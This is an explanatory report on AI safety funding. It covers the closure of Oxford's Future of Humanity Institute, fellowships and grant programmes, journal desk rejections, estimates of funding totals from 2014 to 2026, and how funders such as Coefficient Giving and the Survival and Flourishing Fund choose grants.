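*Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* (Ough, 2024), which draws on interviews with former staff, reports more of the faculty's complaints. FHI's staff used Gmail instead of the university's email system and travelled without filling in risk assessments. They bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, so the faculty kept paying the bill. None of this was serious, but Ó hÉigeartaigh, who managed the relationship, later wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". FHI and the faculty also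 had a deeper disagreement about what counted as good work. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, said that the faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued ideas that could improve the world.

Several staff told Ough that relations worsened after a new faculty chair arrived in 2018. The chair declined to comment. The freeze on hiring and fundraising began in 2020, and every former staff member Ough spoke to believed it was meant to throttle FHI. One of them, Jan Kulveit, had led a forecasting project during the first wave of Covid-19 and was offered philanthropic money to expand it worldwide. The university found the money too difficult to accept because it would have paid for outside software engineers, and the expansion never happened.

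FHI asked Open Philanthropy, its largest donor, to press the university's vice-chancellor for more autonomy, and staff said this was badly received. In August 2021 Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran FHI's programme for young researchers, resigned. In his letter, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but said Bostrom delegated badly and had neglected the relationship with Oxford in favour of his own research. Someone passed the letter to the faculty, and Bostrom thought this set FHI's administrative progress back by about a year. By June 2022 staff numbers had fallen back to their 2017 level.

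In January 2023 Bostrom learned that a critic was about to publish a 1996 email in which Bostrom had claimed that Black people were less intelligent than white people. He released the email himself, apologised and called it disgusting. The university suspended him while it investigated and barred him from contacting his colleagues. In August it told him that it did not consider him a racist and that it accepted his apology as sincere. Later that year the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts. In March 2024 an IT worker told one researcher that FHI was closing and he would have to return his computer. Oxford closed the institute on 16 April.

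The university has said far less. In a public statement, it said that it regularly considers the best structures for academic research and decided to close FHI "after such consideration". It also recognised FHI's contribution to the field. When Ough sent detailed questions, the university replied with the same statement. Bostrom says the university told him privately that it lacked the operational capacity to manage FHI and that the email had played no part, and Oxford has not contradicted him.

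These accounts overlap, despite the anger on FHI's side. Sandberg also says that the faculty had too few administrators to hire the people FHI could afford. The two sides disagree about whether the faculty could have found the capacity and chose not to. Faculty minutes might settle this, but nearly all the public evidence comes from people who lost their jobs or left in frustration. Some of them also criticise FHI, which makes their accounts more believable. Sandberg, for example, admits that FHI put too little effort into university politics and kept its informal structure after outgrowing it.

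The email can't explain the freeze, which began more than two years before the email became public, although it may have reduced support for FHI when the faculty made its final decision. Hostility to the subject is also a poor explanation on its own, because when Ough wrote, the same faculty still housed the Global Priorities Institute, which studied similarly large questions in a more conventional academic style.

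### How the Centre for the Governance of AI left

Allan Dafoe joined FHI in 2017 to start its Governance of AI Program. FHI's researchers had come to think that a technical solution to AI safety might not be enough, because governments and companies would still have to make sure developers used it. Dafoe's programme grew into FHI's largest team. In 2021, during the freeze, it left Oxford and became an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Sandberg says it left to escape the faculty administration's restrictions. It could then recruit and raise money without the faculty's permission, but it no longer had the university's name or administrative support.

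FHI's senior staff discussed leaving as well, but they valued their connection with Oxford and stayed. They also considered joining one of Oxford's colleges, transferring to the physics faculty, and having a chief executive manage FHI while Bostrom directed the research. Staff suspected the philosophers of sabotaging the physics plan, but Ough found no confirmation. Bostrom now says he wishes he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020.

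GovAI's survival suggests that leaving was practical for at least one team. It is weaker evidence that the whole of FHI could have left, because GovAI worked on a single subject that was becoming popular with governments. FHI also paid for research on population ethics, extraterrestrial life and the physical limits of future civilisations, which fewer donors would have wanted to support.

### Fellowships and research grants

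A donor can also pay for research at a university without founding a centre. The cheapest way is to support a doctoral student. FHI started scholarships for Oxford students in 2018 and accepted people from nearly every part of the university, including law, zoology and clinical medicine.

The Future of Life Institute's PhD fellowship was open to students at many universities who planned to work on existential risk from AI. In earlier rounds it paid tuition and fees for up to five years, with a stipend of $40,000 a year in the US, Britain and Canada. The institute has paused the fellowship while it reassesses it. It is not taking applications in autumn 2026, so students hoping to start a doctorate in 2027 will need another funder or a supervisor with a grant.

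Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, mostly funds projects led by academics. In February 2025 it announced 27 AI safety projects under a $10 million programme, an average of about $370,000 each. It ran three calls in 2026, on the science of trustworthy AI, on interpretability and on the safety of many AI agents interacting. It ran the multi-agent call jointly with Google DeepMind, the British research agency ARIA and two other funders, who together offered up to $10 million. Applicants could ask for up to $300,000, or for between $300,000 and $1 million, over one or two years.

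All three calls have closed, and Schmidt Sciences does not accept unsolicited proposals. As of 1 November 2026 it had not announced any winners, although it had promised decisions on the first two calls by the summer. The head of its AI safety programme left for the OpenAI Foundation in July, and its website still lists no successor. Manifund reports these delays but doesn't say whether his departure caused them.

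The US government now offers larger awards through AI Forge, a joint programme of DARPA, the Defense Department's advanced research agency, and the National Science Foundation (NSF). They run it with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the US AI Safety Institute. The programme funds university-led research on interpretability, robustness, assurance and ways of keeping AI systems under control. Its second cycle is open only to US universities and offers awards of about $1.5 million over one year. Abstracts were due by 6 November 2026.

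That is a lot of money for a university laboratory, but it lasts only a year. A professor could use it to buy computing time or employ experienced researchers, while a new doctoral student would need other funding from the second year. The old FLI fellowship supported only one person but could last for a whole doctorate. Sandberg advises anyone starting another FHI that long-term money with few restrictions on the topic is worth more than a big grant.

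Companies have also begun to pay for academic safety research. Mercor, which sells AI training data, announced a $5 million fund in September 2026 for applicants in the US and Britain. The money goes to the researcher's institution, which can be a university, a nonprofit or a small startup. It can cover staff time and the cost of using commercial models.

### What universities and researchers exchange

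*The role of academia in AI Safety*, an online essay followed by a long debate, covers most of the arguments about whether safety research belongs in universities. The essay argues that outsiders rely on academia to distinguish science from quackery, that publishing forces researchers to turn vague worries into problems they can solve, and that students get better mentoring in a university than working alone. Critics often call the field insular, so outside review has some value even when the reviewers are unsympathetic.

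One commenter replied that academia might solve alignment in a hundred years, but the world needs a solution in ten. He thought the pressure to publish pushes people towards small problems they can finish quickly using existing AI systems. One participant pointed out that much of the progress in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the computations inside a neural network, had come from OpenAI and Anthropic. The essay's author answered that academics had invented SHAP and LIME, two widely used methods for explaining a model's individual predictions. Both are right about their examples, which suggests that whether a university or a company is the better place for research depends on the project.

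Tenure, a post that a university can rarely take away, seems well suited to research that may take decades to produce results. Professors such as Russell have it, but FHI's researchers didn't. They were free from teaching, and over time from most of the pressure to publish in journals, but Bostrom hired them for two or three years at a time. Sandberg estimates that about 30 percent received an offer to stay longer. He defends the short contracts as the only way to take a chance on unusual people in a university that found it almost impossible to dismiss anyone.

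Oxford's hiring rules caused other problems. FHI had to follow the university's pay scale, and outside academics sat on its appointment panels. FHI found it nearly impossible to hire senior people from disciplines other than philosophy. Sandberg adds that the preference for candidates from elite universities sometimes prevented FHI from hiring people from under-represented groups.

Donors also have to pay overhead, the charge a university adds for buildings and administration. If a university charges half the direct cost of a project, a $300,000 grant pays for $200,000 of research and $100,000 of overhead. Some funders refuse to pay this much. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports work on new technologies, capped overhead at 10 percent in its 2026 call for AI projects. A low cap leaves more of the grant for research, but it can leave the university paying for administration out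 of other funds. Oxford's stated reason for closing FHI was a shortage of administrative capacity.

Limited computing power hinders technical researchers more than philosophers or policy analysts. Few universities could afford to train a model comparable to those of the leading companies, so academics often study smaller models or pay for access to commercial ones. In October 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA promised computing worth $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. This could help, but the academics who use it would depend on a company that profits from AI development.

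A centre like FHI brings a university money, good students and attention from governments. FHI's staff spoke to the British parliament and the United Nations. In return, the university has to manage the centre's contracts and answer for its director's conduct. A large gift may also change very little. A commenter on the essay suspected that a university would accept an endowment for a professorship in AI safety, let its professors continue their existing work and add "AGI safety" to their CVs. He preferred to fund a particular project by a named professor, which a donor can compare with projects elsewhere.

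Some organisations try to get academic credibility without these costs by staying independent and working with professors, as the Forecasting Research Institute does.

### Seven desk rejections

Publishing in journals is one of the main reasons to work in a university, but two economists, Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, found it very hard to publish a paper on economic growth and the risk that AI causes human extinction. The paper argued that in most circumstances even a very small probability of extinction would justify spending more to reduce the risk. Growiec (2025) reports in *Publishing academic papers on transformative AI is a nightmare* that conference audiences liked the paper, but seven journals desk-rejected it, meaning an editor turned it down without sending it to reviewers. One was *Futures*, a journal about studying the future, whose editors said the topic was outside its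 scope.

An eighth journal rejected the paper after two referees objected that its probabilities were subjective and had no empirical support. One also thought the definitions were too abstract and the paper was wrong to assume that an AI takeover could never be reversed. Growiec replies that nobody can measure how often AI has caused extinction, and that his argument does not need a precise probability. This is a good answer to the objection about probabilities, but he answers the point about reversibility only with a joke about film heroes. In an economic model, the harm from a takeover could depend heavily on whether people can recover from it.

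Growiec thinks that journals prefer data-based studies, which go out of date quickly because AI is changing so fast, and that the idea of extinction frightens editors. The referees' comments fit the first explanation. He has no direct evidence for the second, and editors have more ordinary reasons to reject papers unread. In *Desk rejection is an unfortunate necessity*, Reiter (2026) describes changing his mind about the practice after becoming an editor at a computational linguistics journal. Submissions were rising, and some came from language models or from people with little interest in science.

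How surprising seven desk rejections are depends on the journals' desk-rejection rates, which Growiec does not give. If editors decided independently and desk-rejected half of all submissions, an average paper would be rejected seven times in a row about once in 128 attempts. If they desk-rejected 80 percent, it would happen about once in five. Authors with seven rejections are also more likely to write an angry post than authors whose papers were accepted on the second attempt.

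The case shows that an economics professor with a record in growth theory can struggle to get even a review for a paper on this subject, but not that journals treat the subject unfairly or that the problem is common. A commenter on Growiec's post reported getting about ten papers on transformative AI through peer review after many rejections, and Growiec mentions that a leading journal published an article on existential risk by the Stanford economist Chad Jones. A fairer test would compare how often the same journals desk-reject papers on transformative AI and other theoretical papers by authors with similar records.

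## Grant records: who gives and how much

Thirteen of the main private funders gave about $566 million to AI safety in 2025, and estimates of their giving in 2026 add up to about $1.85 billion. Both sums come from adding the rows of a table in Manifund's bulletin of 1 November 2026. Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of each total. The figures are rough. Two counts of one funder's giving in the same year can differ by a factor of two or more, for example because one covers more programmes or was made before the funder had finished publishing its grants.

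### How people count the money

Funders' own grant lists are the most detailed source. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, which Stephen McAleese updated in January 2025, uses these lists to add up, by year, the grants meant to reduce risks from advanced AI. To avoid double counting, it leaves out Open Philanthropy's gifts to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), the predecessor of the Transformative AI Fund. These gifts made up about half of the LTFF's money.

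Many grant lists are incomplete. EA Funds, which ran the LTFF, has 700 LTFF grants worth $30.6 million in its public database, but its payout chart shows 823 worth $35.5 million. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund says it has made more than 150 grants but publishes no list of its own. Manifund's grant database, Trace, shows $25 million in giving by this fund in 2026, most of it as a lump estimate. Manifund's bulletin gives a figure of $40 million for the same year, which its compiler learned from private communications.

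Other figures come from funders' statements about their plans. Longview Philanthropy gave its aim of moving $200 million in 2026 in hiring materials that it has since taken down. An organisation that is recruiting has a reason to quote an ambitious figure, and plans also change quickly. In March 2026 Berger wrote in his letter for Coefficient Giving that its AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, but by September Coefficient expected that giving to almost triple.

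US nonprofits also have to file public annual tax returns. These cover money actually paid, so they are a useful check on announcements, but they come out long after the grants. They show which legal body paid, which may not be the donor. For example, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which calls itself a "virtual fund" because it helps donors decide where to give, keeps a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. This is an account whose holder recommends gifts for the foundation to make, and the foundation's tax return would list those gifts as its own. McAleese used tax returns only to help estimate what AI companies spend on safety.

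### Estimates from 2014 to 2026

The earliest estimates are in *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, which tries to count money when it was spent. It assumes that researchers with grants from the Future of Life Institute's 2015 round spent none of the money in 2015, 37 percent in 2016, 31 percent in 2017 and the rest later. About $2.6 million of the roughly $7 million round would therefore count toward 2016. Counting commitments instead would have put the whole round in 2015 and roughly tripled that year's total. The estimates also include safety researchers at companies, at a guessed cost of $300,000 each.

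The article came out in February 2017, so its figure for that year was a forecast, and its author called the 2017 data "a very loose guess". McAleese quotes the forecast as about $9 million, but the figure in the article is $10.5 million.

McAleese cites an estimate by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that people in effective altruism spent about $40 million on AI safety in 2019, and one by the philosopher Toby Ord that put spending on AI risk in 2020 at between $10 million and $50 million. McAleese's own figures for 2023 include $46 million from Open Philanthropy, about $30 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $4.3 million from the Long-Term Future Fund.

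McAleese counted $111.2 million in funding for 2024, including $10 million from the US National Science Foundation and $9.9 million in grants from OpenAI. One of his readers had earlier projected $189 million for that year, partly by assuming that the Future of Life Institute would spend $30 million from a large cryptocurrency donation. McAleese later estimated that the institute spent $5 million.

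| Year | Estimate | Source | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million | *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* | Spending by nonprofits, universities and companies |
| 2015 | $3.28 million | Same | Same |
| 2016 | $6.56 million | Same | Same |
| 2017 | $10.5 million (forecast) | Same | Same |
| 2019 | About $40 million | 80,000 Hours | Spending by people in effective altruism |
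| 2020 | $10–50 million | Ord | Spending to reduce AI risk |
| 2024 | $111.2 million | McAleese | Grants, without companies' own research |
| 2025 | $566 million | Manifund (rows added) | Grants from the main private funders |
| 2026 | $1,852 million (expected) | Manifund (rows added) | Same |

These estimates show a thousandfold increase in twelve years, partly because the later one uses a wider definition of the field. The 2014 estimate covered only groups working explicitly to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines. The 2026 total includes the OpenAI Foundation's work on "AI resilience", which extends to biological threats and AI's effects on young people.

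Figures from one funder, Coefficient Giving, are a better guide to recent growth. It says it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. That would be about a sixfold increase in two years. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its biosecurity grants, which are separate, also grew from $30 million in 2024 to more than $150 million by September 2026.

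Coefficient's totals count commitments, and some of the largest grants cover several years, such as $68 million over three years for Epoch AI. Grantees' yearly spending will therefore rise more slowly than these totals.

### The main funders in 2025 and 2026

The amounts in this table are in millions of dollars and come from Manifund's bulletin. Among the funders listed, the Astralis Foundation is a British nonprofit that pools money from more than a dozen donors and funds work mainly in Asia and Europe. The GTR AI Safety Fund in Berlin gives away money from the German technology investor Jan Beckers.

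| Funder | 2025 | Expected 2026 | Where the 2026 figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Staff statement |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Compiler's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | Hiring materials, since removed |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | Funder's stated maximum |
| Astralis Foundation | – | 100 | Job advertisement |
| SFF | 35 | 64 | Announced results of its main round |
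| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Funder's forecast for its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | Private communications |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | Compiler's estimate |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 | Grants up to 1 November, extrapolated |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | – | 10 | Pledge of €50 million over three to seven years |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 | Grants up to 1 November, extrapolated |
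| Transformative AI Fund | 1.2 | 4 | Money left over from the LTFF, plus fundraising |

A dash means the compiler had no figure, not that the amount was zero. Astralis says it raised and spent more than $30 million in its first 18 months, and some of this was probably in 2025. BlueDot's zero is $9,516 rounded down.

The figures for 2026 vary greatly in quality. Only the figures for SFF, BlueDot and Manifund come mainly from published grants or recommendations, and together they make up less than 5 percent of the total. Coefficient's figure combines money it has committed with what it expects to commit by December. The OpenAI Foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in AI resilience grants, but it had published no list of them by November. The compiler's estimate for the foundation in 2026 is nearly twice that amount.

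The table also leaves out government programmes and some other funders. The Future of Life Institute, for example, made eight grants worth $7.08 million in 2025, more than Manifund gave.

### The largest funder's share

Coefficient's share of the 2025 total, in millions of dollars, is

409 ÷ (409 + 60 + 30 + 35 + 15 + 10 + 6 + 1.2) = 409 ÷ 566.2 ≈ 72 percent.

For 2026 it is

1,000 ÷ (1,000 + 250 + 200 + 100 + 100 + 64 + 45 + 40 + 20 + 11 + 10 + 8 + 4) = 1,000 ÷ 1,852 ≈ 54 percent.

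The 2025 share is fairly robust. Manifund's compiler reached $409 million by adding two of Coefficient's public grant lists, $324.3 million from its Navigating Transformative AI Fund and $85.0 million from its GCR (global catastrophic risk) Opportunities Fund. The second fund probably includes some grants that have little to do with AI. Using Coefficient's own total of $351 million instead lowers the share only to 69 percent.

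The expected drop in Coefficient's share to 54 percent is much less certain because it depends mostly on two funders, the OpenAI Foundation and Longview. If the foundation made no AI safety grants in 2026 and Longview gave the same amount as in 2025, the share would still be 68 percent. That case is extreme, since the foundation has already described grants it intends to make. But most of the apparent move away from a single dominant funder comes from money that nobody outside these two organisations can yet trace to grantees.

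Double counting has a smaller effect on the total. Coefficient gave BlueDot $25.6 million in 2025, so BlueDot's 2026 grants may largely be Coefficient money already counted in 2025. The Tactical Opportunities Fund made $2.8 million of its 2026 grants through Manifund, and the LTFF put about $2 million into the first Lightcone round. Removing all three overlaps would lower the 2026 total by about $16 million, or less than 1 percent. Longview could have larger overlaps with other funders, but it doesn't publish enough to check.

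The share would be different if calculated by donor. Coefficient directed over $1 billion across all its causes in 2025, and over $200 million of this came from donors other than Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. Coefficient hasn't said how much of the outside money went to AI. If outside donors also supplied about a fifth of its AI funding, Good Ventures provided roughly 58 percent of the 2025 total for AI safety. In 2026, however, Moskovitz is also paying for $29 million of SFF's main round and planned to put about $5 million into Lightcone's. Coefficient's share matters more to applicants, since its staff choose the grants. Moskovitz and Tuna's share is a better measure of how much the field would lose if they stopped giving.

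### Open Philanthropy in 2024: $63.6 million or $168 million

McAleese counted $63.6 million from Open Philanthropy for 2024, about $104 million less than Coefficient's later figure for the same year.

Scope probably explains much of this gap. According to Berger's letter, the technical safety team gave $46 million in 2024, which would leave about $122 million of the $168 million for security, field-building and other work. McAleese's count is higher than $46 million, so he must have included some of that other work, but he can't have included most of it. He aimed to measure funding for research on risks from advanced AI, which could easily exclude grants for conferences, student groups or career advice.

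The difference between commitments and disbursements explains little, because both figures count each grant in full in the year the funder made it. McAleese notes that this makes Open Philanthropy's totals fluctuate from year to year, citing an $11 million grant in 2021 that CHAI, the Berkeley centre, was to receive over five years.

McAleese made his count within weeks of the end of 2024, when many of that year's grants may not have been published, and found 38 percent of the eventual figure. Coefficient's two public lists for 2026 show how much such a count can miss. At the start of November they contained $287 million in grants for the year, which is less than Coefficient says it committed in August alone and only 29 percent of what it expects to commit in 2026. The comparison exaggerates the delay, because the year was not over and many of the biggest grants were recent. Still, late publication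 alone could explain most of the gap in McAleese's count.

Some grants are probably missing from the public list even after a year. Berger's letter says the technical team's 2025 money went to more than 200 grants, but the list has only 189 for the whole Navigating Transformative AI Fund that year. Open Philanthropy also chose not to publish some grants.

Coefficient also sometimes appears to change a grant's date or category. In the two weeks before 1 October 2026, the 2025 total for its GCR Opportunities Fund fell from $97 million to $85 million. Changes of this size can make two careful counts disagree, but they are far too small to account for $104 million.

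Scope and late publication are therefore both large enough to matter, but how much each contributed can't be determined from the published figures. McAleese shared his code, so somebody could rerun it on the current database. Scope would be the main cause if the total stayed near $64 million, whereas a much higher total would mean that he had counted too early.

### SFF in 2024: $19.86 million or $41 million

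McAleese used $19.86 million as SFF's total for 2024 and estimated that $13.2 million of it went to AI safety. SFF's own chart shows $41 million for the year. This difference is easier to explain because SFF publishes all the components of its total.

The lower figure is the amount SFF expected donors to pay out in its main grant round, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). SFF also ran a separate round for computer hardware that could help verify agreements about AI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) puts this at $4.1 million. Finally, a small committee made grants on its own initiative, without taking applications. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Initiative Committee* page lists 28 of these for 2024, which add up to $16.6 million. The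 three programmes come to

$19.86 million + $4.1 million + $16.6 million ≈ $40.6 million,

which rounds to the $41 million on the chart. SFF doesn't publish this sum itself, but the match is too close to leave much room for another explanation.

The committee was new in 2024, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. Counting only the grant rounds missed half the money that year because SFF had started giving it out in another way. The method had worked reasonably well before then. For 2023, McAleese's figure was about $30 million, and SFF's chart shows $33 million.

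Money that donors promised and never paid is a poor explanation here, because McAleese's figure for SFF's main round was already the amount SFF expected donors to distribute. SFF does warn that some recommended grants may fall through, and this happens at other funders. In a payout report for the LTFF covering 11 months from May 2023, Zhang, Parikh and colleagues reported $6.29 million in recommended grants and $5.36 million paid, about 15 percent less.

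The chart doesn't measure AI safety funding either, because the committee's grants included $1 million for the foundation behind the Signal messaging app, $400,000 for Rootclaim, which analyses disputed questions using probabilities, and $300,000 for the statistics website Our World in Data. Leaving these out and keeping McAleese's estimate for the main round gives about $32 million for AI. About $1 million of that came from the Future of Life Institute, which joined the hardware round and mentions it on its *2024 Grants* page. Adding both organisations' full giving would count that $1 million twice.

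Correcting the 2024 figures to $168 million for Coefficient and $32 million for SFF raises McAleese's total for that year from $111 million to about $234 million. Funding then grew about 2.4-fold in 2025, compared with fivefold on the uncorrected figures. The true increase was probably smaller still, because McAleese's 2024 list has no separate entry for Longview, which was already directing substantial sums.

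### What SFF funded in 2025

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended $34.33 million in grants in 2025, and donors were expected to pay out $34.92 million, according to its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025). One analyst looked through the websites of the 89 recommended organisations and assigned each to one or two causes based on its work over the previous two years. For each cause, the analyst calculated a minimum, counting only grants to organisations that clearly worked mainly on it, and a maximum, counting the whole grant to every organisation that did some work on it, then used the midpoint as the best guess.

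| Cause | Best guess | Range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | $29.4 million | $28.2–30.6 million | 86 percent |
| Biosecurity | $2.6 million | $2.3–2.9 million | 7 percent |
| Other catastrophic risks | $0.2 million | $0.03–0.3 million | 0.5 percent |
| Everything else | $2.1 million | $1.3–2.9 million | 6 percent |

The ranges are narrow, so the large share for AI doesn't depend on how the analyst classified a few borderline organisations. The analyst's impression was that SFF used to spread its money more widely, with more for nuclear risk and general catastrophe preparedness. Some of the shift happened because several existing grantees moved to working mainly on AI.

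"AI" here covers much more than research. SFF's 2025 recommendations include $1.6 million for the AI Policy Institute and $583,000 for a centre that trains journalists to cover AI, as well as technical groups such as FAR.AI and METR. The analyst counted forecasting among the miscellaneous causes, although Metaculus, for which SFF recommended $750,000, hosts many forecasts about AI. The AI Futures Project, which writes scenarios about advanced AI, got at least $1.5 million. Calculating SFF's total for AI forecasting would therefore require going through the grants again.

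### What is missing from the lists

Grant records rarely include rejected applications, but a few funders publish how many applications they received. The LTFF accepted 159 of 825 (19 percent) in the period that Zhang and colleagues covered. In 2026, grantmaking.ai, an initiative within Manifund, divided $1 million among 33 of 581 projects, although its reviewers had endorsed 91. Coefficient says it expects to keep turning down many proposals, even good ones.

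Without seeing the rejected proposals, an outsider can't tell why a topic received little money. Perhaps nobody wanted to study it, or perhaps many people applied and the funders thought their plans were weak. Funders could also have made it clear in advance that they weren't interested, in which case even a complete file of applications would contain nothing on the topic. Anyone studying how funders influence research would need to distinguish these cases, which can't be done from grant amounts alone.

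The lists also don't show what the grants achieved. SFF describes the purpose of most of its grants only as "general support", so a reader often can't tell what the grantee planned to do, let alone whether it worked. Finding out requires a follow-up like the one Open Philanthropy did on the 2015 grant round. Coefficient treats the amount it gives only as a proxy for how many promising opportunities its staff are finding.

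Funders sometimes edit their grant records after publishing them. SFF lowered its total for the 2026 main round by about $1.4 million in the two weeks after announcing it. It also withdrew a recommendation for one researcher because of his public statements and removed him from the list. He had already received an earlier, faster grant. Anyone comparing funding over time should therefore save a dated copy of the data.

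The biggest gap in the grant records is what AI companies spend on their own safety teams, since a company doesn't make grants to its own staff. McAleese estimated this for 2023 by multiplying the number of safety researchers at each company by their typical salary, then doubling it to cover other costs. He chose to double it after looking at two nonprofits' tax returns. MIRI's total expenses were 1.6 times its wages, and Redwood Research's were 3.3 times. For Anthropic he guessed 10 to 40 safety researchers at about $600,000 each. His total for Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind and a smaller company, Conjecture, was $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million.

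McAleese thought this estimate was probably too low, because companies spend far more than nonprofits on computing. It is also badly out of date, as it was made when Anthropic had 164 employees, according to LinkedIn. His range for universities was even wider, from $220,000 to $64 million a year, depending on whether he counted only academics in effective altruism or also others whose work might help.

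Even an accurate figure for company spending would be hard to compare with grants. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* points out that when a researcher moves from a poorly funded nonprofit to OpenAI, the measured cost of their work rises about tenfold. Total spending then goes up even though the research may be much the same.

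## Funders' procedures: how grants are chosen

Funders rule out most potential projects before choosing which to fund, when they decide who looks for projects, whether people they don't know can apply, and how many people must approve a grant. One funder could therefore accept a proposal that another would never consider.

### How Coefficient Giving finds grants

Coefficient Giving's staff usually find grants through their own research rather than through applications, according to Manifund. Most of its AI teams cover a particular theme, and Coefficient says staff time is the main limit on its impact. A topic can therefore go unfunded because no grantmaker has had time to look into it, even if its staff would all agree that it matters.

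Public calls for proposals are the main exception. In 2025 Open Philanthropy ran a call offering about $40 million for technical safety research, and it listed 21 research areas and marked some as higher priorities. Such a list can influence people who never win a grant, since a doctoral student may choose a project because it is on the list, and a rejected applicant may carry on with the plan anyway. Publishing the list also lets critics challenge the funder's priorities, which is much harder when a grantmaker privately decides not to pursue a topic. By November 2026, Coefficient's open calls were for training, events and other field-building rather than research.

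Coefficient also changed its approval process so that a typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. It wanted more decisions made close to the people who know most about a project, and it removed other steps that caused delay. An unusual proposal probably has a better chance when only two people have to approve it. But fewer people can now catch a mistake, and mistakes could be expensive. Most of the grants above $20 million that Coefficient has made for global catastrophic risks date from 2026. The grant to Resolution alone was $160 million, about 16 percent of what Coefficient expects to commit to the field this year. Coefficient describes this process only for typical grants, so one this large may have needed more approvals.

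Grantmakers also influence proposals before applicants submit them. Coefficient encourages its strongest grantees to plan for more computing power and higher salaries. After such encouragement, Redwood Research came back with bigger plans, and two grantmakers recommended more than $70 million for it over two years. The grant record lists the amount but not who suggested asking for that much.

Coefficient launched Project Tailwind in September 2026 to find people to start new organisations. It publishes a list of initiatives it wants to fund and invites submissions from founders, especially people who now work at leading AI companies. It offers $200,000 to $2 million for the earliest stage, $2 million to $20 million for the next, and $20 million to more than $200 million for organisations ready to grow. There is no deadline, and Coefficient automatically filters out submissions that are unrelated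 to catastrophic risks from AI or that look AI-generated.

Applicants to an ordinary call for proposals choose their own question, but in Tailwind, Coefficient proposes much of the question and the founder brings a team and a plan. This is a sensible way to fill gaps that existing organisations have no reason to fill. But Coefficient can't list a gap that nobody there has noticed, and founders who want funding have less reason to look for gaps that aren't on its list.

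### The S-process, step by step

An application to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) can enter the main funding round if any one of about 40 "Speculators" gives it a grant. Jaan Tallinn or an SFF adviser chooses the Speculators, and each has a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 for quick "Speculation Grants" that they can approve on their own. An evaluator can also add an application that no Speculator has supported, but this is rare. SFF says in its 2026 rules that over 95 percent of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received a Speculation Grant.

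The Survival and Flourishing Fund's evaluators, called Recommenders, must skim every application that received a Speculation Grant, and they choose some to study in detail. According to the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), an evaluator then specifies a "marginal utility function" for each application, which gives the amount of good the next dollar would do, depending on how much the applicant already has. This amount normally declines as funding grows, because an organisation spends its first money on what it needs most. The evaluators discuss the applications and revise their functions.

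The funder writes similar functions for the evaluators, stating how valuable it would be to let each of them direct another dollar. An algorithm then divides the budget. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) describes this as the evaluators taking turns, each assigning some money according to their own priorities. The "S" in "S-process" stands for simulation, because the software can recalculate the grants for many ways of delegating the money. In 2025 the funder could also adjust the final amounts.

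### An example with two evaluators

Suppose a funder has $600,000 and the algorithm distributes it in steps of $100,000. Two evaluators, Ana and Ben, judge three applicants, each of which can use up to $300,000. The table shows how many points each evaluator gives to each applicant's first, second and third $100,000.

| Applicant | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability lab | 10, 9, 7 | 4, 3, 3 |
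| Forecasting group | 8, 6, 5 | 8, 7, 5 |
| Policy school | 0, 0, 0 | 9, 6, 2 |

The funder first trusts them equally, so they take turns, starting with Ana.

1. Ana gives $100,000 to the lab (10 points).
2. Ben gives $100,000 to the policy school (9).
3. Ana chooses the lab again, because its second $100,000 (9) is worth more to her than the forecasting group's first (8).
4. Ben gives $100,000 to the forecasting group (8).
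5. Ana gives the lab its third $100,000 (7). She would have preferred to give the forecasting group its first, but Ben has already paid for that.
6. Ben gives the forecasting group its second $100,000 (7).

If the funder decides to trust Ben twice as much and gives him two turns for each of Ana's, the policy school's grant doubles and the lab's falls by a third, even though neither evaluator has changed any scores.

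| Method | Lab | Forecasting group | Policy school |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | $300,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| Ben's weight doubled | $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Average of the scores | $300,000 | $300,000 | $0 |

The last row shows the result if the funder averaged the two evaluators' points. The school's first $100,000 would average 4.5 points, a lower score than any payment to the other two applicants, so the school would get nothing. When the evaluators take turns, Ben can fund it without Ana's agreement. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) intends this result. Its *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement* describes the process as designed to favour projects that at least one evaluator is excited about, rather than those that every evaluator is excited about.

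SFF allocates some of the grant money through the Synthetic Mean Recommender, an artificial evaluator created by averaging all the evaluators' functions. In 2025, this accounted for $3.58 million, about a tenth of the total.

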